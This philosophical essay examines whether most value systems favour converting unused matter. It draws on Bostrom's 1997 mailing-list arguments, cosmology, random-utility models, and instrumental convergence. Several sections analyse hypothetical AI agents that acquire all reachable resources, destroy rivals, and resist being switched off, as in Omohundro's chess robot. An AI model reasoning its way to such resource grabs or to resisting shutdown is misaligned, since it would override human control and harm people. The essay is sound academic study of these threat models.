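# Whether Most Plausible Utility Functions Favour Converting Unused Matter into Structured Configurations

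## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

As far as anyone can tell, almost all the matter in the universe is lifeless and unused, and the light from stars in empty systems goes off into space. Some writers on the far future, including philosophers and roboticists, have asked what a civilisation would do with that matter if it could rearrange it. Many of them have answered that almost any such civilisation would want to rearrange it, whatever else it cared about.

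The claim is that most plausible utility functions rank an outcome in which unused matter has become some structured configuration above one in which the matter stays as it is.

The word "some" matters because the claim requires only one configuration that the agent prefers to unused matter. Let m stand for leaving the matter alone and C for the set of configurations that an agent could bring about. The claim is that, for most plausible utility functions u, at least one c in C has u(c) > u(m). Agents can therefore disagree completely about what to build (one wants gardens, another wants computers) and still agree that bare rock is not the best use of the rock. The claim does not imply that any structure is better than none, since an agent that fits it might still prefer bare rock to nearly everything that other agents would build.

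### What the terms mean

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. For example, an agent might be deciding whether a lifeless moon becomes a garden, stays as it is, or becomes a rubbish tip. The agent likes the garden best and the tip least, so we can assign 1 to the garden and 0 to the tip. (These two numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer.) To place the untouched moon between them, we offer the agent a choice between the moon left alone for certain and a gamble that yields the garden with probability p and the tip otherwise. We then raise p until the agent no longer cares which it gets. If that happens at p = 0.3, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and so is the untouched moon.

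This agent favours conversion, since 1 is more than 0.3. But if its engineers can offer only a 20% chance of a garden, with a tip if they fail, the attempt scores 0.2 and the agent leaves the moon alone. It still fits the claim, because that depends on how an agent ranks the outcomes. The gaps between the numbers determine what risks it would take to act on its preference.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, builds its scale of value in the same way, with human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The method works only for preferences that meet the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C, and some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good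 as B. Mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two others must not reverse their order. Some moral views fail the first condition because they hold that certain outcomes cannot be compared. The wider term "value system" covers whatever an agent or a moral theory treats as good, whether or not a utility function can represent it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even a view that a utility function can represent need not recommend always bringing about the best outcome. It may include rules that forbid some ways of reaching it.

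"Plausible" has two readings, and writers on the subject switch between them. A moral philosopher means values that might be correct, while a forecaster means values that some powerful agent might come to have. The standard example of the difference is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Nobody defends its values as ethics, but some people take seriously the possibility of a machine with values about as strange. "Most" cannot be a simple count, because there are infinitely many mathematically possible utility functions, and for every one that ranks leaving the moon untouched last, another ranks it first. The claim therefore has to be a judgement about which values are likely to be correct, or likely to have holders, and is only as certain as that judgement.

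Unused matter is matter and free energy (energy available to do work) that no agent has arranged or drawn on for a purpose, such as lifeless planets or starlight lost to space. A structured configuration is an arrangement that an agent chooses because it realises or serves some value, and conversion turns unused matter into such an arrangement. Futurists have named some extreme cases. In the wiki entry *Utilitronium*, Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior define the term as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, by analogy with "computronium", matter optimised for computing power. For a paperclip maximiser, utilitronium is paperclips. They add that no uniform material would be best for more complex values, so a structured configuration can also be something varied, such as a habitat with forests and inhabitants.

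Last, an agent may value a thing for its own sake (final value) or as a means to something else (instrumental value). A sculptor who wants to turn an asteroid into a statue places final value on the statue. A mining company that wants the same asteroid for its nickel values it only instrumentally, and would drop the plan if it found cheaper nickel elsewhere.

### Early statements

The idea predates the terms now used for it, and appears in J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). Bernal, a physicist, predicted that man would not be content to live as a parasite on the stars but would "invade them and organize them for his own purposes", chiefly to obtain energy. He calculated that even if people used all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, they would still waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output. He saw stars as reservoirs of energy that drain about as fast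 as their bulk allows, and expected a civilisation that needed energy to turn them into efficient heat engines. He thought it possible, but less likely, that people would one day have no use for energy and care about stars only as spectacles.

In *After Life* (1989), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, ended a forecast about robots and the copying of human minds into computers with a civilisation spreading outward from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind". In his *Pigs in Cyberspace*, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1993, the inhabited part of the universe becomes an arena where every bit of activity is a meaningful computation.

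Bernal based his forecast on a need for energy, and Moravec based his on the spread of mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a version that did not depend on a particular goal. In August 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, were arguing about self-replicating nanomachines and whether the first power to master them would eliminate its rivals. One correspondent asked why a society with such technology would care about conquest and expansion when the traditional motives were disappearing. In a message of 28 August headed *Re: Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) mentioned the usual answer, that Darwinian pressure leads life to fill whatever space is available, but said he thought it weaker than many people supposed. He preferred to imagine a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, that wants to "organize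 as much matter as possible" in the way it thinks most valuable.

Another member of the list asked how such a mind could work out which arrangement was optimal. Bostrom replied on 29 August that he took the values as given, whether they came from a designer or arose by accident. He argued that a superintelligence that held them, whatever they were, was more likely to realise them than one that did not. The claim is general because this step does not depend on what the values are, though Bostrom made an exception for values that involve respect for independent individuals.

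Bostrom's version is wider than the one stated above because it also covers matter already in use. Strategic and ethical reasons aside, his superintelligence would not care whether the matter was "virgin territory" or material that another computer had already organised in an inferior way. Restricting the claim to unused matter makes it easier to defend, because taking over someone else's computer raises questions of theft and war that using an uninhabited moon does not. Even the restricted claim drew an immediate objection from Anders Sandberg (1997), who argued on the same list that an agent might count natural or unchanged systems as good.

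A second statement, about whole civilisations this time, comes in an essay on what philosophers could contribute to forecasting. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, was discussing the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no trace of extraterrestrial intelligence has turned up, and needed to know whether a civilisation able to colonise space would choose to. He thought the reasons strong. "Whatever a civilisation values, it can have more of it" by colonising space than by staying at home. Safety pointed the same way, because a single aggressive civilisation anywhere would eventually arrive and turn the home planet into material for its own constructions. He rejected a more familiar reason, that the Sun will burn out, since a dying star gives its inhabitants a motive to move to another star and no motive to spread without limit. (The essay carries the date 9 April 1997, but Bostrom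 revised it in October 1997 and again in September 1998, so the passage may be later than the mailing-list message.)

The sentence about having more assumes that what a civilisation values comes in amounts that grow with territory. That is true of happy lives or computing power, but much less obviously true of keeping a promise or preserving one well-loved valley.

### How much matter is within reach

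A preference about distant matter has no practical effect unless someone can reach that matter, so the question is partly one of physics. The usual proposal for reaching it is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material wherever it arrives, though nobody has built one. In the scheme Bostrom describes in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, a civilisation needs to launch only one probe, which it sends to another planet in its own system. The probe reproduces a couple of times there, its offspring leave for other stars, and each of them does the same on arrival. Bostrom expected a machine that could build atom by atom to pause only briefly at each stop, perhaps for hours or days. Human settlers would take far longer because they would have to found a society before they could send anyone further.

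In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that anyone starting from Earth could ever affect between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If every probe makes two successors, the seventieth generation has about 10²¹ members and the seventy-seventh has more than 10²³, enough for every one of those stars. The main constraint is travel time, since galaxies can be millions of light years apart. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation that already spanned a star system could relatively easily start colonising the entire reachable universe, using modest amounts of energy.

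The reachable universe has an edge because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t, set to 1 today. A light signal that leaves now can cover, on a map of the universe as it is today, a total distance of

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

As a(t) grows, each further year of travel covers less of the map. On the standard cosmological model, the growth approaches an exponential, with lengths doubling about every 12 billion years, so the total distance a traveller can cover on the map approaches a finite limit. Ord calculates a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. Telescopes can still photograph galaxies beyond it, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025)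 reports that most of the galaxies in deep-sky pictures like the Hubble Deep Field are that far away.

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside that sphere, less than 5% of those visible from Earth. Forethought uses the same number. Ord calculates 17.5 billion from a recent estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, then rounds up to signal the uncertainty.

Twenty billion is also an upper limit, because it assumes travel at the speed of light. A craft that sustains a fraction F of light speed reaches F times as far, and therefore F³ times as much matter. Bostrom's illustrative speed in *Predictions from Philosophy?* was a tenth of light speed, which reduces the total a thousandfold, to about 20 million galaxies. About 98% of the matter in the region is dark matter or thin intergalactic plasma, and Ord doubts that anyone could use much of either. The region's size also depends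 on whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaves as it does in the standard model. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies.

None of this is urgent on a human timescale. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, but that is only one part in five billion of the total volume, and losing 1% would take some 50 million years. Ord concludes that a long delay would be worth it if it even slightly improved what a civilisation went on to do.

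### Ranking, acting and being good

Discussions often conflate three claims: that most value systems rank conversion above leaving matter alone, that most agents would carry conversion out, and that conversion would be good. This report is about the first claim, and examines what agents would actually do as a consequence of it.

An agent may prefer an outcome without acting to bring it about. The agent with the moon preferred a garden but left the rock alone because the odds were poor. Other agents may follow a rule against interfering, or have little influence, as one voter among billions does. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in the 1997 exchange. In a message of 4 September, he argued that a power with advanced nanotechnology and no ethical motives would gain by eliminating its competitors. He noted that this did not mean an actual power would do so, since it might have ethical motives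 and might not make perfectly rational decisions.

Whether the conversion would be good is also a separate question. A paperclip maximiser prefers a galaxy of paperclips to a galaxy of stars and would build it if it could, but few others would consider the result an improvement. When another member of the list suggested that he was siding with the conquerors, Bostrom answered on 27 August that he had discussed only what was likely to happen, not what would be nicest.

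Two arguments support the ranking claim. The first, the direct argument, is that most value systems give final value to something that unused matter could become, such as happy lives or works of art. The processes that formed stars and rocks did not select for any of these things, so some other arrangement of the same matter would almost certainly contain more of them.

In the instrumental argument, an agent that does not care what happens in a region of space still has reason to take and use the matter there, because energy and raw material help with almost any aim it might have elsewhere. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence.

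## The direct argument: why untouched matter is rarely the best arrangement

Imagine a belt of lifeless asteroids around a distant star, and an agent with the technology to rebuild it as anything that physics allows. The direct argument for thinking that the agent would prefer to rebuild it goes in five steps:

1. The agent's value system ranks the possible arrangements of the belt.
2. The natural arrangement is one of a vast number, and the processes that produced it did not select for what the agent values.
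3. The agent can therefore almost certainly reach some arrangement that it ranks higher.
4. The gain from that arrangement exceeds the cost of producing it.
5. Nothing in the agent's values forbids producing it.

The ranking claim depends only on the first three. Resource use and permission matter when we ask whether the agent would go ahead, although an agent that treats spent fuel as part of the outcome will already have included resource use in its ranking.

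The argument does not apply to some agents. An agent that does not care what happens in the asteroid belt assigns every arrangement of the rocks the same utility, so it prefers no other arrangement to the current one. Someone who believes that a god put the rocks where they ought to be will reject the premise that their positions were not selected for value. For everyone else, the inference that a better arrangement is within reach depends on counting the possible arrangements.

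### Counting arrangements

Suppose the belt consists of only ten cells, each either empty or full. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, including the natural one. Suppose also that an agent's utility for each arrangement is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. Every arrangement is equally likely to get the highest number, so the natural one ranks first with probability 1/1,024, and about 99.9% of such agents would prefer a different arrangement. With 100 cells, that probability falls to about one in 10³⁰, and a real asteroid belt has far more than 100 parts.

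This result depends on the agent having many options. If the agent can build only one alternative, the natural arrangement beats it half the time. With k alternatives, the natural arrangement ranks first with probability 1/(k + 1), so one in ten random agents with nine alternatives would want to leave the belt alone.

Costs matter even more. Let any change cost the agent an amount c on the same 0-to-1 scale. The agent now leaves the belt alone whenever the natural arrangement scores within c of the best alternative, and the probability of that is

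P = ∫ min(1, x + c)¹⁰²³ dx, for x from 0 to 1, which is about c + 1/1,024.

With 1,023 alternatives, the best one nearly always scores close to 1, so an agent keeps the natural arrangement only if it scores above roughly 1 − c, where c is the penalty for making a change. If that penalty is a tenth of the whole range of scores, about 10% of random agents leave the belt alone, a hundred times as many as when there is no penalty. Adding more cells barely reduces that percentage.

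People who make the direct argument usually assume that c is tiny for an advanced agent. In a 1999 exchange about whether a superintelligence would care about its supply of atoms, Bostrom argued that it would have a motive to take them if they made it better off, "however slightly". *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, objects to this kind of assumption. A cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says costs are low for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its desires. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. The objection seems right to me where we know nothing about the agent.

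The objection that converting matter uses resources needed elsewhere is weaker if we know the agent wants something material. Such an agent could leave the work to self-copying probes and use few resources that it could have put to other purposes.

The same count is equally a reason to change a garden or a city, since each is one arrangement among many, as the rubble was. If one random agent rebuilds the belt to its own taste and hands it to a second, the second will want to change it with probability 1,023/1,024, the same as if the first had never touched it.

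The count also gives no reason to expect the best arrangement to look structured. Call a row of ten cells orderly if it is all full, all empty, or a full block next to an empty block. Only 20 of the 1,024 arrangements are orderly, so a random agent's favourite looks like noise about 98% of the time. With 100 cells, 200 of about 10³⁰ arrangements are orderly. The favourite still meets the definition of a structured configuration, because an agent chose it for its value, but an observer could not tell it from rubble. We have to say which utility functions are plausible before we can conclude that agents would prefer habitats, computers or works of art, and not just something other than untouched matter.

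### What "most" and "plausible" could mean

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom asked whether all possible civilisations end up in a similar state, and he faced the same kind of difficulty in deciding which ones count as possible. He considered every civilisation that the laws of physics permit, then only those that fit what we know about ours, and then almost all of the reasonably probable versions of ours, which he still thought much too vague. There are at least four ways to make this choice for utility functions, and they lead to different answers.

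The random agents above come from a uniform measure, which favours no outcome over another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out conditions for such a measure to model complete ignorance about an agent's final goals. The probability distribution over utility functions must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It must also be regular, so that every set of functions with non-zero volume has positive probability. Symmetry is enough to produce the figure of 1/1,024 as long as ties have probability zero, so the utilities need not be drawn independently.

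Gallow also samples desires at random, and proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act over the other. A list of possible desires alone therefore cannot show what an agent would do.

On the uniform reading, the claim is nearly certain but nearly uninformative, because most of the arrangements these functions rank highest are noise. Many of the functions are also not what anyone would call values. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* repeats a point from Rohin Shah's writing on value learning, that one can trivially model seemingly anything as a utility maximiser. For example, a boulder rolling downhill maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact path it takes and 0 to every other. Only some intelligent systems are goal-directed in a more useful sense, and a uniform measure gives them no extra weight.

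We could instead give more weight to simple utility functions. A common choice is the weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the function's shortest description. Specifying an arbitrary pattern of ten cells takes ten bits, which lowers the weight by a factor of 1,024, whereas "as full as possible" stays short however many cells there are. This weighting restores the preference for order, because short descriptions tend to pick out regular or repeated things such as paperclips.

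But simplicity also helps the natural arrangement. "Leave everything as it was" is a short description too. And a lifeless region is extreme in ways that simple values mention, since it contains no pain, no life and no artefacts. Suppose that all ten cells are naturally empty, and that the agent's utilities come about in one of these ways:

| How the agent's utilities arise | Chance that "all empty" is best |
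| --- | --- |
| A separate random number for each of the 1,024 arrangements | 1/1,024 |
| A coin toss for each cell decides whether the agent wants it full or empty | 1/1,024 |
| Only the number of full cells matters, with a random number for each total from 0 to 10 | 1/11 |
| One coin toss decides whether the agent wants as many full cells as possible or as few | 1/2 |

If the belt naturally had five full cells and five empty ones, the agent in the last row would always want a change. So with simple values, the answer depends on the region's starting state and on whether a preference for "more" is likelier than one for "less". Description length also depends on the language, so anyone can make a function short by giving it a one-word name.

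A forecaster would instead ask which values evolved or designed agents are likely to have. Bostrom listed some basic values "out of the hat", without endorsing any of them as a prediction: maximal total pleasure, the average of what present humans want to want, maximal consciousness or religious experience, maximal reproduction, maximal practical utility (such as safety or computing power), and annihilation. Pleasure, consciousness, reproduction and computing power all give an agent a use for the asteroid belt. Annihilation does not obviously do so, and nobody knows what people want to want. The list seems to support the claim strongly, but four of its six entries include the word "maximal", which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

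The agents we know best are people, and few of them resemble maximisers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that although most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, very few seek total and permanent control over humanity. Most find the prospect unappealing, quite apart from their poor chances of success. This is good evidence that not everyone will try to take everything. It is weaker evidence about how people rank outcomes, since someone who doesn't want to rule others might still think a dead asteroid belt would be better with a few forests in it.

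Evolution also weakens the assumption that natural arrangements and an agent's values are unrelated. Human tastes formed among natural things, which may well be part of why people like rivers and night skies. I expect this liking to protect a living valley much more than an asteroid belt that no one has ever seen.

Designed agents may have narrower values still. Gallow grants, as a fair concern, that training a system for a particular task may make it more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing. Whether the system has a use for the belt depends on the task.

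The last reading, which is closest to what moral philosophers mean by "plausible", counts only values that would survive careful reflection. Reflection probably removes some attachments. In Bostrom's example, people presumably value golf because it is fun, and would not insist on it if direct brain stimulation could give them much more fun without side effects. He expected that once agents could edit their desires, their higher-order desires (about which desires to have) would determine what happened to the world.

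It is unclear which way that would push. Bostrom also allowed that if there were a sound reason against indiscriminate colonisation, every superintelligence might discover it. Billy Brown, his correspondent in 1999, thought a superintelligence would invent its own ethics, and did not expect it to worry about anything as prosaic as atoms. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that agents would converge on a motivation to promote the good, even under reasonably good conditions. It rejects today's moral agreement and past moral progress as grounds for optimism. If that is right, agents would still hold a variety of values after reflection, and we have to consider each kind separately.

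### Happiness, knowledge and action

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) briefly survey theories of value to work out why an ancient civilisation might choose to lie dormant. They assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources", and they divide the theories into those that assign value to states of the world and those that assign it to actions.

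Their first example of a valuable state is happiness. A civilisation that wanted happiness would use its resources to produce as many maximally happy minds as possible, with some trade-off between the number of minds and how happy each one is. One that wanted knowledge would use its resources for processing and storage. In both cases, they hold that total value rises with resources, possibly more than proportionally.

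This is true of total happiness, but not necessarily of average happiness. Suppose a thousand minds each have a happiness of 8, and the asteroid belt could support another thousand at the same level. Filling the belt would double total happiness from 8,000 to 16,000 but leave the average at 8. Someone who cares about the average has no direct reason to fill the belt unless its inhabitants would be happier than the people who already exist.

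Goals about knowledge divide in a similar way. A civilisation that wants to know everything could use an enormous computer for a long time. One that wants to know whether a particular theorem is true needs a single proof, and storing a second copy in another galaxy would not add to its knowledge.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that actions need resources too. An action with discernible effects must leave the world in a distinguishable state and therefore change information, so even value that "resides in the doing" can count as information processing. The physics seems right, but it establishes only that activities such as dancing use energy. An agent that values dancing may not want a trillion dances. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology first would be irrational for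 that agent because it would delay the milk.

Sandberg and colleagues recognise one important limit in their 2017 paper. As space expands, the distant parts of an intergalactic civilisation permanently lose contact with each other. If value requires contact, as when knowledge counts only if the whole civilisation shares it, there is little point in spreading far beyond a supercluster (a very large group of galaxies). They estimate that a supercluster 100 megaparsecs across holds about 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of matter of all kinds, compared with 2.3 × 10⁵² within reach of probes at 99% of light speed. An agent that needs contact therefore has a direct use for roughly one part in 70,000 of the matter it could reach. A message would still take 326 million years to cross the supercluster. The limit does not apply if value lies in the happiness or beauty of each place by itself.

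They also consider civilisations that are unsure of their own values. Such a civilisation, if it cannot renegotiate its plans after launch, may want to leave room for other theories of value, including those of any aliens it meets. This is a reason to prefer arrangements that someone can revise, and a reason against turning every asteroid into the same thing.

### Duties, relationships and the past

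The survey leaves out much of what people care about. For example, a person with one planet can fulfil the duty not to lie as completely as a person with a billion, and has fewer occasions to break it. Some duties, such as rescuing people in danger, do require resources, but an empty asteroid belt contains nobody to rescue.

Duties can also forbid conversion outright. Bostrom makes an exception for respecting independent individuals. This exception matters less for lifeless rock than for someone else's computer, unless the agent thinks it has duties to beings who might later evolve nearby or arrive with a claim to the rock.

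Relationships are with particular individuals. A parent who loves a daughter does not want as many daughters as possible, and converting a second galaxy cannot produce more of an existing friendship. Extra resources might keep a friend alive for longer, but that is an instrumental argument, because the matter is only a means.

Values about the past are even harder to serve with extra matter. No arrangement of asteroids can change whether a massacre happened or whether a dead man kept his word. People can build memorials from extra matter and preserve an original, but they cannot make more originals.

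Bostrom thought that attachments like these would fade. He used the term "sentimentality values" for values that depend on an object's history or its association with a loved one, and gave the example of a curl of hair from a lost lover. He argued that people value such things, at least in some cases, only for their psychological effects, which future technology could produce more efficiently by acting on the brain directly. This is persuasive for someone who keeps the curl to feel nostalgic, but it fails for someone who wants the actual hair and would feel cheated by a perfect copy, even if the copy produced the same feeling. Bostrom concedes this when he limits his claim to "some cases".

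So "nearly all goals" is too strong if we count goals one at a time. A good many are local or finite, and say nothing about a distant asteroid belt. But hardly anyone has only one goal. Suppose an agent's utility is

U = H + εW,

where H covers everything it cares about at home, W is the happiness or beauty of faraway places, and ε is a small positive number. Nothing that happens in the belt affects H, so the agent ranks arrangements of the belt by W alone, however small ε may be. A person who cares overwhelmingly about family and friends, and very slightly about whether distant places contain happy creatures, still prefers a belt full of happy creatures to bare rock.

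This seems to me the best version of the direct argument for human-like values, since it does not depend on random utility functions or require anyone to be a maximiser. It has two weaknesses. A slight dislike of altering nature would, on its own, tip the ranking against conversion just as easily, so an agent with both feelings has to weigh them. And if ε is tiny, so is the gain, and an agent that ranks conversion higher would still never carry it out if that required even a modest sacrifice at home.

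### Forste's objection

The argument so far assumes that the agent knows what it wants the belt to become. Eric Watt Forste (1997) questioned this assumption in *Goo prophylaxis*, an August post to the Extropians list. He had asked Bostrom how a superintelligence could identify the optimal arrangement. Bostrom had conceded that translating values into a detailed description of the best physical state might not be trivial, but he expected a superintelligence to "junk the other computers in the universe" if they stood in its way.

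Forste answered that only simple values would make the translation trivial, and he suspected that agents with such values would quickly lose out to agents with more complex ones. An agent with complex values would find the calculation hard, and would probably avoid destroying computing hardware for fear of accidentally making the overall state worse. It would also have little need to destroy anything, because it could buy as much computing power as it could afford. He saw existing hardware as a resource to use, not as "raw feedstock atoms".

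Two days later, Bostrom answered another member, Carl Feynman, who had asked why trade would not be more profitable than conquest. Bostrom compared the costs and benefits of destroying a rival that refused to merge. The victor would use some resources in the fight, might suffer some damage, and would lose whatever the rival could have produced for trade. In return, it would gain half of all the resources anyone would ever colonise and would be safe from attack by the rival. It could use the captured resources to produce what the rival would have sold. Forste called the conclusion "flat-out false" because it ignored comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Bostrom, following another member, Hal Finney, replied that the victor would not lose access to the rival's resources, since it would absorb them.

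These economic arguments give an agent no reason to spare unused matter, because an asteroid has no labour to sell and so there is no trade to lose. The best use of an asteroid is also hard to find, but the ranking claim requires only one arrangement that is better than the rock. An agent can recognise an improvement without knowing the best possible use, just as a family can tell that a house is better than a vacant lot without comparing every possible house.

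The difficulty matters more if conversion is irreversible. Suppose an agent can turn a moon into a garden worth 10. There is a one-in-five chance that further study would reveal a use worth 30, and the delay reduces the payoff by 1. Planting the garden now yields 10, while waiting has an expected value of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 13, so the agent should wait. Once the study is finished, it should convert the moon whatever the result. To justify leaving the moon alone forever, the agent would have to keep expecting each further round of study to gain more than the delay loses. That could postpone conversion for a very long time, because galaxies drift out of reach slowly, but the agent would still only be delaying conversion.

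Forste does not seem to have wanted abstention either. In 1996 he imagined a superintelligence that was a "true value pluralist" and pursued many unrelated projects at once, and in October 1997 he suspected that such beings would need scarce physical resources for their projects. An agent of that kind would use a great deal of matter in many different ways.

Other members of the list offered a stronger reason for restraint, the loss of information. Forrest Bishop compared destroying existing systems to burning the Library of Alexandria. He argued that a superintelligence would at least know that it couldn't foresee the consequences, and he dismissed the idea that it could reconstruct what it had lost. Bostrom found the objection "completely unconvincing" but did not say why in that message. Their disagreement makes little difference for lifeless matter. Bishop himself called free energy,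 space and matter the lowest and most available resources and thought arrangements of atoms far more important, which is a reason to preserve complex existing systems and build with lifeless matter instead.

Sandberg put the point about keeping things into a formula. If K is the cost of keeping the biosphere, R the cost of removing it and C the cost of recreating it, then an agent will preserve it if K < R + C. The formula assumes that the agent will want the biosphere back, and it leaves out what else the agent could do with the material. If p is the chance of wanting the original again and B is the benefit of the alternative use, the condition becomes

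K + B < R + pC.

For Earth's biosphere, C is enormous, and if nobody can ever recreate the biosphere, no finite B is large enough while p stays above zero. The fear of an irreversible mistake could then support leaving it alone permanently. For one lifeless asteroid among millions of similar ones, C is close to zero because another asteroid would do just as well. The agent might want to survey it first, in case it holds some record of how its system formed. After that, the decision depends on whether B exceeds the value of the resources the work would use.

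## The instrumental argument: taking matter one does not care about

The direct argument does not apply to an agent that cares only about its own planet, because it does not care what happens to a distant asteroid belt. But the asteroids contain metal and the star they orbit gives off energy, and the agent may have a use for both at home.

In the best-known early version of this reasoning, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. More space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get those too,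 and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Omohundro assumed that such a machine would maximise expected utility, because agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, paying for fuel without getting anywhere better. A machine able to rewrite itself would want to remove that flaw. This is a reason to expect consistent preferences, but not preferences that take a lot of resources to satisfy. A robot whose goal is to play one good game of chess is as consistent as one whose goal is to play as many as possible, but it has much less use for extra matter.

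Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

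*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on superintelligence, compares instrumental goals to fuel, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to refuel. The comparison supports the claim that most agents want some matter. But drivers stop pumping when the tank is full, so it takes a further argument to show that most agents want all the matter they can reach.

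### From some matter to all of it

Bostrom begins his version of that argument with an objection. People accumulate far more than they need to survive, much of it to gain status, mates and influence. A superintelligence with no society to impress might therefore stop at a modest level, perhaps enough hardware to run its mind and a virtual world.

He thinks this underestimates what matter is good for. The value of a lump of rock to an agent depends on the available technology, and mature technology could turn rock into almost anything. The agent could build computers to think faster or for longer, run simulated civilisations, keep backups of itself, or build defences. These projects could easily use up more than one planet.

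Getting the matter also takes fewer resources once von Neumann probes exist, because an agent needs only one successful launch. Even a marginal benefit could then justify the expansion. Bostrom applies this to an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. The agent could use distant matter to calculate better ways of arranging the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. The returns would diminish steeply, but the process might go on indefinitely as long as the resources required kept falling too. He argues that discounting the future would not stop the expansion either. The result would be a sphere of infrastructure growing at some fraction of the speed of light until cosmic expansion put the remaining matter out of reach.

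For the agent that cares only about home, though, the sphere should stop growing sooner. If anything a probe builds is to affect the home planet, a signal or a ship has to come back, and the round trip has to fit within the limit of 16.5 billion light years. So even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light can go out at most half that distance. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so it contains roughly 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

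Defence gives the agent no reason to send probes past the halfway point. An attacker that set out from beyond that point after a probe had reached its starting place would never reach the home planet. If the attacker had set out earlier and was on course to arrive, the probe would meet it before passing the halfway point. About seven-eighths of the matter within reach is therefore useless to an agent with purely local values. Such an agent might still let its probes continue past the halfway point if stopping them were more trouble than it was worth, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

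Bostrom makes some exceptions. Expansion may be a poor use of resources for agents that can't make probes easily or that have rivals of similar power. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might choose not to develop a technology, because it has no use for the technology, has a final value that forbids it, or has made a binding promise. It may also fear that the technology would make its own break-up more likely or more damaging, as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels. Self-copying probes seem to raise that worry, since they are powerful and end up too far away for anyone to supervise.

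### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom extends the argument in a footnote to an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips, a goal that sounds very easy to satisfy. After making them, the agent cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it uses extra resources to check. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has higher expected utility. Bostrom adds the condition that there is "no relevant cost" to the agent in doing so.

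Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the initial chance of an error is one in a million, and that each check halves whatever chance remains. The nth check then raises expected utility by

10⁻⁶ / 2ⁿ.

The first check is worth one in two million. The ninth is worth about two in a billion, and the tenth slightly less than one in a billion. The agent stops after nine checks if each has a downside of one in a billion on the same scale, and never stops if checking has no downside.

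Reducing the disutility of each check from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to matter in practice, still limits the agent to 79 checks. Even if the first check used a kilogram of matter and each later one used twice as much as the last, 79 checks would consume about the mass of Mars. That is an absurd amount for 32 paperclips, but far less than the mass of a galaxy. The argument for unlimited acquisition requires the disutility of each check to be exactly zero or to keep falling as fast as the benefit does.

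Checking can have a relevant cost even for an agent that doesn't get bored and doesn't mind spending, because anything that lowers the probability of 32 good paperclips counts as a cost. Handling the clips might bend one, and a fleet of probes might malfunction or attract someone who melts the clips down. A one-in-a-billion risk of that kind per check is enough to end the process at nine. Doing nothing also has risks, and an agent might expand because it thinks those are larger. The choice then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is greater, and nobody knows that in general.

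A second preference would also break the tie. A very faint dislike of building things would stop the paperclip checker after a few dozen tests, just as a very faint liking for distant happy creatures was enough to favour conversion in the direct argument.

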